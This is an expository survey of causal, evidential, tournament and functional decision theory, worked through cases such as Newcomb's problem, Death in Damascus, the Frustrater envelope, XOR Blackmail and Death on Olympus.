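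A coin toss between the boxes would be worth $50 if the predictor couldn't foresee the result. Spencer and Wells therefore assume that the agent can't randomize, or that the predictor detects and severely punishes randomizing. They also give an everyday example, in which a commuter chooses between two highways and a ferry and expects other commuters to think the same way. The example doesn't quite fit, because the faster highway is only slightly quicker than the ferry and the other is much slower, so CDT would recommend the ferry at even credences.

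Another of their cases is closer to Ahmed's coin. An agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. A predictor has put $100 behind the button it expects the agent not to press, and nothing behind the other. Using the right hand adds $5, but the predictor is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and only 50% accurate about left-handed ones. Agents who use the right hand therefore average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, and those who use the left average $50. Using the left hand means paying $5 to be unpredictable. It is a dominated act, because pressing the same button with the right hand always pays $5 more. Spencer and Wells think the agent should use the left hand anyway.

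They nevertheless take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They treat it differently because an agent there can be confident of taking both boxes and also confident that this maximizes causal expected utility. By contrast, a right-hander who becomes confident about which button they will press also becomes confident that it is the wrong one.

The other reason is that left-handers and right-handers all choose in rooms that contain $105, so neither group can blame its circumstances. In Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes can, because they usually choose in a room with $1,000, while people who take one box usually choose in a room with more than $1 million. This reason seems the stronger of the two, and it applies to Ahmed's case too. Lu says that Death puts the man in a bad situation for which CDT is not to blame, but one of the two cities is safe for everyone who meets Death, including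 those who buy the toss.

It is hard to find a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope here. Borchert and Spencer argue in *Newcomb, Frustrated* that even a compromise between EDT and CDT will not work. In their hybrid of the two problems, the boxes contain $200 in total, and the agent may take the envelope for free or pay $20 for it. If a second predictor expected the agent to pay, the envelope and both boxes each contain an extra $40.

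With perfect predictors, paying is worth $60 according to EDT, the free envelope $40 and each box nothing. According to CDT, paying is worth $20 less than the free envelope, and at least one box is worth $60 or more above the envelope. Borchert and Spencer think that anyone with both intuitions should take the free envelope, but no weighted average of the two theories' values ranks it first. If EDT has more than half the weight, paying ranks above the envelope, and otherwise one of the boxes does.

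### Is taking the envelope just risk aversion?

Solomon thinks people prefer the envelope because it is safe, and that a version of CDT can allow for this. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility starts with an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Standard expected utility weights each improvement by the probability itself, while a risk-averse agent might use its square.

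Suppose the agent's credence is 0.5 that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Each box then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100. Each box's risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25, so the agent should take the $40. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the agent's deliberation has an equilibrium at which it is about 85% confident that it will take the envelope.

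Solomon concedes that this makes the envelope permissible but not required. An agent who is sure that the predictor expected the envelope is sure that each box contains $50, and will prefer a box however risk-averse they are. Spencer and Wells could reply that people who take the envelope end up richer whatever their attitude to risk. Solomon answers that this reply relies on how likely each prediction is given the agent's choice, and causal decision theorists have rejected such reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

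Changing the amount in the envelope can test whether risk aversion explains the preference for it. If the envelope holds $40, an agent with even credences between the two boxes only needs to prefer $40 to an even chance of $100, as many people do. If it held $10, the agent would have to be far more cautious to take it. Yet with a 90% accurate predictor whose errors are evenly split, people who take a box average only $7.50. If the envelope still seems clearly right at $10, risk aversion is probably not the whole explanation.

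Risk aversion doesn't help with Ahmed's coin, as Solomon accepts, because tossing it is no safer than choosing a city when the man's credences are even. Solomon takes this as a sign that Ahmed's case differs from the Frustrater, although Borchert and Spencer call the Frustrater a variant of it.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

In both cases so far, a follower of CDT passes up something worth having. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer that CDT recommends accepting even though the buyer loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. She and the buyer both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

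At least one box always contains money, since the seller never expects the buyer to take both. The buyer's credences that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. But the box that the buyer takes contains money only 25% of the time, so the average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and EDT recommends walking away.

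The seller doesn't need to predict especially well. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the box she expected the buyer to leave. According to CDT, buying one of the boxes would have an expected gain of at least 5 cents, but the buyer would lose 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. The seller also has a financial reason to make the offer, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

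A buyer with an unpredictable coin could toss it to choose a box and gain 50 cents on average. But CDT permits this only when it rates the boxes equally, and even then doesn't require it. The seller can also prevent this gain by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer randomize. The buyer would then lose the full $1 by tossing the coin, so CDT again recommends choosing one of the boxes outright.

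A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday unless he accepts. On Monday he treats that purchase as a fact about the world and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

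Defenders of CDT can point out that it also gives different advice at different times in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent loses control over the prediction once the examination is over, and that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

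Others have found similar cases. In one that Solomon credits to Spencer, an agent chooses between a room with $35 in it and a room where they will face the Frustrater. CDT recommends the $35 because the agent expects to take a box in the other room, even though the $40 envelope is also there. Solomon's risk-averse agent can avoid settling for $35 by planning to take the envelope. In Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, an agent can choose between two boxes now or be paid $1,000 to wait five minutes before choosing, and CDT recommends turning down the money.

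### Giving up precise credences

The inequality assumes that the agent has a definite credence in each possible prediction. Borchert (2023) argues in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* that someone facing the Frustrater should not have such credences. A track record can show how often the predictor is right about people who make each choice, but not how likely each prediction is this time. Without those credences, the agent can't calculate causal expected utility, so CDT doesn't rule out the envelope. The agent lacks them in Newcomb's problem too, but CDT still recommends taking both boxes there because that choice dominates.

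Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the agent choose by considering a range of credences and valuing each act by the credence that gives it the lowest expected value. Buying either of the seller's boxes then looks like a loss, so the buyer declines. Under the same rule, the agent prefers the envelope to either box, and the coin to either city, since the coin is worth $499 wherever Death is. The agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the rule never favours a dominated act.

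For that reason, it also recommends pressing the button with the right hand, which Spencer and Wells think is a mistake. It is just as cautious when nobody has predicted anything. If $100 were split between two boxes in some unknown way, it would recommend a $40 envelope over either box, whereas Borchert thinks all three choices would be reasonable.

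## Do other decision theories give stable advice, and at what cost?

Considering a range of credences stops the advice from changing but makes the man very cautious. Other theories keep precise credences and leave out only his credence about what he will do, which is what makes the advice change. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls a theory stable if it can rank the acts using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. EDT is stable in this sense, and so are several revised versions of CDT.

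CDT stops permitting an act once the man settles on it. Gallow argues that we should want a stable theory because a permission that lapses whenever someone uses it is not a permission.

Armendt replies that CDT's new advice is an update, not a retraction. Unlike an adviser who wavers for no visible reason, one who changes the advice as relevant information comes in does nothing wrong. The comparison isn't perfect, since the only new information here is that the client is about to follow the advice. But Armendt also seems right to point out that a dislike of instability doesn't favour one act over the other. It is a reason to look for another theory, and the choice of theory then depends on the drawbacks of each.

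### What every stable theory gives up

Gallow proves that one cost is unavoidable. The Sure Thing Principle, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, allows people to ignore possibilities in which their choice makes no difference. If someone offers a bet that the world will end tonight, no money will change hands if it does end, so one can decide by supposing that it won't. Gallow's causal version covers any event E that the choice does not affect:

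If A and B are equally rational supposing that E does not happen, then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B supposing that E happens.

CDT satisfies this principle. Gallow shows that no stable theory can satisfy it, given three assumptions. The theory must rank any two acts as better, worse or equal. It must reject an act that is certain to yield less than some amount when every other act is certain to yield more. For a risk-neutral agent, it must treat a 50% chance of $100 like a certain $50, so that only expected values matter.

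Two variants of Death in Damascus can illustrate Gallow's abstract proof. In both, survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, fleeing itself doesn't reduce utility, and Death predicts perfectly.

In Lazy Death, Death has a 20% chance of ignoring the book and going to Aleppo, whatever the man does. If that happens, staying saves the man and fleeing kills him, so staying is more rational. Otherwise he faces the original problem, in which the cities are symmetrical and a stable theory must rank them equally. By the Sure Thing Principle, staying is more rational overall.

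In Merciful Death, Death follows the book but has already decided to spare 40% of the people he expects to stay. He takes only half the remaining years of those he spares, whichever city they are in, an outcome worth 0.5. He spares nobody he expects to flee. If the man is spared, the two cities are equally good for him, so under the principle he should ignore that possibility. That leaves the original problem, and staying and fleeing must be equally rational.

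But the expected values in the two variants are identical:

| | Supposing he stays | Supposing he flees |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value of fleeing | 0.8 | 0 |

The 0.2 comes from a 20% chance of survival in Lazy Death and a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5 in Merciful Death. A stable theory must treat the two variants alike because only expected values matter. But under the Sure Thing Principle, the agent must stay in one variant, while in the other the options must tie.

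CDT avoids this problem because supposing that an event doesn't happen can change the man's credence about his own choice. In Merciful Death, CDT ranks the cities equally when he is 62.5% sure he will stay. Only people who stay receive mercy, so if he supposes there is no mercy, that credence falls to 50%. This is also the credence at which CDT ranks the cities equally in the original problem.

Stable theories violate the principle in different cases. EDT favours staying in both variants, by 0.2 to 0. This violates the principle in Merciful Death, where the man stays because staying is a sign of mercy. A theory that permits any act with positive credence in equilibrium violates it in Lazy Death, by permitting the man to flee. Gallow counts Arntzenius's theory as stable but not Joyce's, because the advice of Joyce's theory can depend on the agent's initial credences. He notes that Joyce's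 theory violates the principle anyway.

A weaker principle applies only when both acts lead to exactly the same outcome if E does not happen. Gallow proves that a stable theory can't keep this principle if it also lets agents ignore an option that is certain to be worse than all the others. CDT doesn't let them do this, as a case called Three Doors shows. Door P always pays $100, and door X always costs $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to choose X, and nothing otherwise. CDT recommends Q to an agent who is more than about 99% sure of choosing X, but it recommends P if X is removed. Gallow thinks verdicts like this are why people look for a stable theory.

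### A tournament between acts

Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) is a stable revision of CDT that compares acts two at a time. As before, U_A(B) is the causal expected utility of B on the supposition that the agent chooses A. Then A beats B if and only if:

U_A(A) − U_A(B) > U_B(B) − U_B(A)

Each side measures how much better an act is than its rival, supposing the agent chooses that act. If both sides are negative, the agent will regret either choice, and the recommended act is the one they will regret less.

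In the original Death in Damascus with a perfect predictor, the man gets 1 less in whichever city he chooses than he would have got in the other, so the theory permits either. In Podgorski's unequal version, survival is worth 1,000, and staying in the home city, near friends and family, is worth 100 whether the man lives or dies. If he stays, he gets 100 and would have got 1,000 by leaving, a shortfall of 900. If he leaves, he gets nothing and would have got 1,100 by staying, a shortfall of 1,100. The theory recommends staying because the shortfall is smaller, and EDT also recommends staying. Unlike EDT, the theory still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one, whichever choice we suppose the agent makes.

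When there are more than two options, Podgorski's theory compares every pair. His working rule permits any act in the smallest set whose members all beat every act outside it. If the man can buy Ahmed's coin toss for $1, the rule requires him to buy it, because after buying it he would have been only $1 better off walking to a city, whereas after choosing a city he would have been $499 better off with the coin.

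This is an attractive set of verdicts, but the theory has its own oddities. In Three Crates, which Podgorski takes from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, a perfect predictor fills three crates as follows:

| | Predicts A | Predicts B | Predicts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Take C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, so the theory permits all three. If C were not available, the theory would forbid A, because B is never worse than A and may be better. Adding C therefore makes A permissible. Podgorski accepts this and thinks it is reasonable to permit every option in such a puzzling case. Permitting A is easier to accept because A is the only crate that pays anything to the people who choose it, while C, the only ratifiable choice, pays them nothing.

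Another of tournament decision theory's verdicts is harder to accept. A predictor puts $10,000 in box A if it expects the agent to take A. If it expects B, it puts $1,000 in box B and $1 million in the agent's bank account. The theory requires taking A, because someone who takes A is $10,000 better off than if they had taken B, while someone who takes B is only $1,000 better off than if they had taken A. If the predictor is always right, people who take A end up with $10,000 and people who take B with $1,001,000. Podgorski replies that the million is beyond the agent's control, as in Newcomb's problem. But B, like A, is ratifiable here, whereas taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not, and forbidding B seems strange. Podgorski mentions an amendment that would permit both.

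The theory also gives up the Sure Thing Principle. In Merciful Death it requires staying, because the chance of mercy reduces the regret of people who stay.

Other revisions include Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which compares each act with the average of the options, supposing one chooses that act, and David Barnett's graded ratifiability. Solomon adds risk aversion to CDT. Spencer and Wells, according to Neal, disallow decision rules that rely on quantities to which the agent lacks stable access.

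### EDT and the termite letter

EDT gives stable advice without revision. It recommends buying the coin, and staying in Damascus when fleeing costs $1. Soares and Levinstein still reject it because of a case called XOR Blackmail ("XOR" means that exactly one of two things is true).

A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

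- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will not pay.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. Paying is worth −$1,000 by EDT's formula, because it shows that she has no termites, and refusing is worth −$1 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. CDT recommends refusing.

Suppose 1% of homes have termites and the predictor is never wrong. People who would refuse to pay receive the letter only when they have termites, and they lose $10,000 on average. People who would pay have termites just as often, but they receive the letter whenever they have none, so they also give the blackmailer $990 on average and lose $10,990 in total.

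A defender of EDT can reply that among people who receive a letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. A similar comparison favours buying Ahmed's coin, so critics who rely on such averages in the coin case need to explain why averages don't count in the letter case.

### Can deliberation make EDT agree with CDT?

Some evidentialists have tried to avoid CDT's criticisms by arguing that an agent who knows their own beliefs and desires should stop treating their act as evidence about the world. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. If it works, the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent supposes, and EDT's formula gives the same result as CDT's. (Soares and Levinstein think that XOR Blackmail is immune to this defence.)

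Huttegger's model makes this happen gradually. As the agent deliberates, their credence moves towards the act that EDT currently favours, while the probabilities of each state given the different acts move towards each other. Saira Khan, in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies the model to a version in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and b the probability that he is there given that she flees. Then:

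V(stay) = 10a

V(flee) = 10(1 − b) − 1 = 9 − 10b

Staying and fleeing have equal expected value when a + b = 0.9. If Death is 99% accurate about both choices, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99, so their sum is 1 and EDT favours staying. Khan thinks it plausible that the two probabilities approach each other at the same rate and meet at their average, in which case their sum stays at 1. At the end both are 0.5, so staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4. The agent is then certain that she will stay, whereas Joyce's deliberator ends up undecided.

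In Newcomb's problem, EDT's advice depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their sum. EDT favours taking one box only if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1 million. Deliberation shrinks that difference to zero, so EDT eventually recommends taking both boxes, however the individual probabilities change.

Khan finds that EDT and CDT can reach the same state in Death in Damascus only under two conditions. The probabilities must not approach each other by the shortest path, and the two processes must run at exactly the right relative speeds for the agent to arrive at CDT's equilibrium. (Under the shortest-path rule, she can end there only if she starts with the right credence and a + b = 0.9, in which case deliberation has not changed her mind.) Khan calls this kind of agreement forced. It is also unclear why an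 evidentialist would want it, since EDT already tells the agent to stay and save her money.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to agree with EDT about Death but advise against paying the blackmailer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, developed it from earlier proposals by Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under FDT, agents should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it is run.

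*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares a person and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, so will the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a prediction can likewise depend on how the person decides, even if the predictor made it years earlier.

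FDT's formula has the same form as CDT's, but a CDT agent imagines changing only his act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of his decision procedure and everything that depends on it. Soares and Levinstein assume that Death predicts the man by running a copy, or near copy, of his procedure. When fleeing costs $1, the man reasons that if his procedure's output were "flee", Death would be in Aleppo, and he would die $1 poorer. If it were "stay", he would die in Damascus and keep the dollar, so he stays. If Ahmed's coin is available, he buys the toss, because it gives him an even chance of survival, while choosing either city himself means certain death.

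In XOR Blackmail, FDT recommends refusing to pay. The predictor takes account of what the homeowner would do, so her decision procedure influences whether the letter comes, but it doesn't influence whether she has termites.

### Death on Olympus

In their most direct challenge to CDT, Soares and Levinstein add a third destination. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods first, which is worth $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

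| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing Olympus is a dominated act, since going to either city is better wherever Death is. CDT therefore recommends one of the cities, where Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting, and the man gets 0. FDT recommends Olympus because, if the man's decision procedure chose it, Death would be there and the man would get 500. EDT also recommends Olympus. Tournament decision theory, like CDT, rules it out, because it never permits an act that every alternative dominates.

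The example also works with an imperfect predictor. If Death is right 90% of the time and his errors are evenly split between the other two places, climbers average about 450 and people who choose a city average 100. Climbers do better on average whenever Death is right more than about two thirds of the time.

A causal decision theorist will answer that dominance should decide, because Death has already chosen where to go. A man who meets him on Olympus would have survived in either city and been $500 better off. On this view, his $500 is a consolation for making a bad choice in a situation that happened to reward it. Joyce defends taking both boxes in a similar way, arguing that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people.

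Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be unfair in this way. Someone could invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they think a problem is unfair only if people are rewarded for how they decide, and Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will choose. Death does too, since he would meet a follower of CDT on Olympus if he expected the follower to go there. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't show that climbing is rational, because the causal decision theorist can still reply that the man can't change where Death has gone.

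FDT's claim that Death's location depends on the man's procedure also needs more support than it has. If the procedure is deterministic and outputs "climb", it is logically impossible for it to output "stay" on the same input. But to compare his options, the man has to ask what would follow if it did. Soares and Levinstein admit there is no full theory of such questions, or of how similar two procedures must be for one to count as a version of the other. They think the answers are clear enough in the cases they discuss.

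Soares and Levinstein's treatment of Egan's cases suggests that the gap matters. In Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein treat being a psychopath as dependent on the agent's procedure, so FDT recommends not pressing. In Murder Lesion, they suppose that the lesion makes some people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever FDT recommends. FDT then recommends that everyone else shoot, using the original 20% chance of having the lesion.

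They concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors that an agent following FDT can't control. Causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes in much the same way. Both sides therefore agree that some correlations shouldn't guide choice, but FDT still lacks the theory it needs to determine which ones.

### What counts as doing well?

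MIRI's announcement of Soares and Levinstein's work, *New paper* (2017), says that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every case they consider. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often make such claims without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander's examples include Joyce's conviction that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem and Soares and Levinstein's statement, in the 2020 version of their paper, that EDT is right about Death in Damascus and CDT is wrong.

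"Utility gained" does not specify whose gains to compare. In XOR Blackmail, among all homeowners, those who would refuse to pay do better than those who would pay, but they do worse among homeowners who receive a letter.

Sjölander proposes asking how much utility people would get on average if a policymaker made everyone follow a given theory. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on whether the predictions would change too. CDT does better than EDT only if switching people from EDT to CDT would add less than 0.001 to the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes.

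Sjölander does not analyse Death in Damascus, but one can apply the same measure to Death on Olympus. If everyone switched from CDT to FDT and Death's predictions changed to match, each person would get 500 instead of nothing. If his predictions stayed the same, the switch would make everyone worse off. A causal decision theorist can accept both results, because a policymaker who acts before Death makes his predictions may be able to influence them, while the man in Damascus chooses too late to influence the prediction about him.
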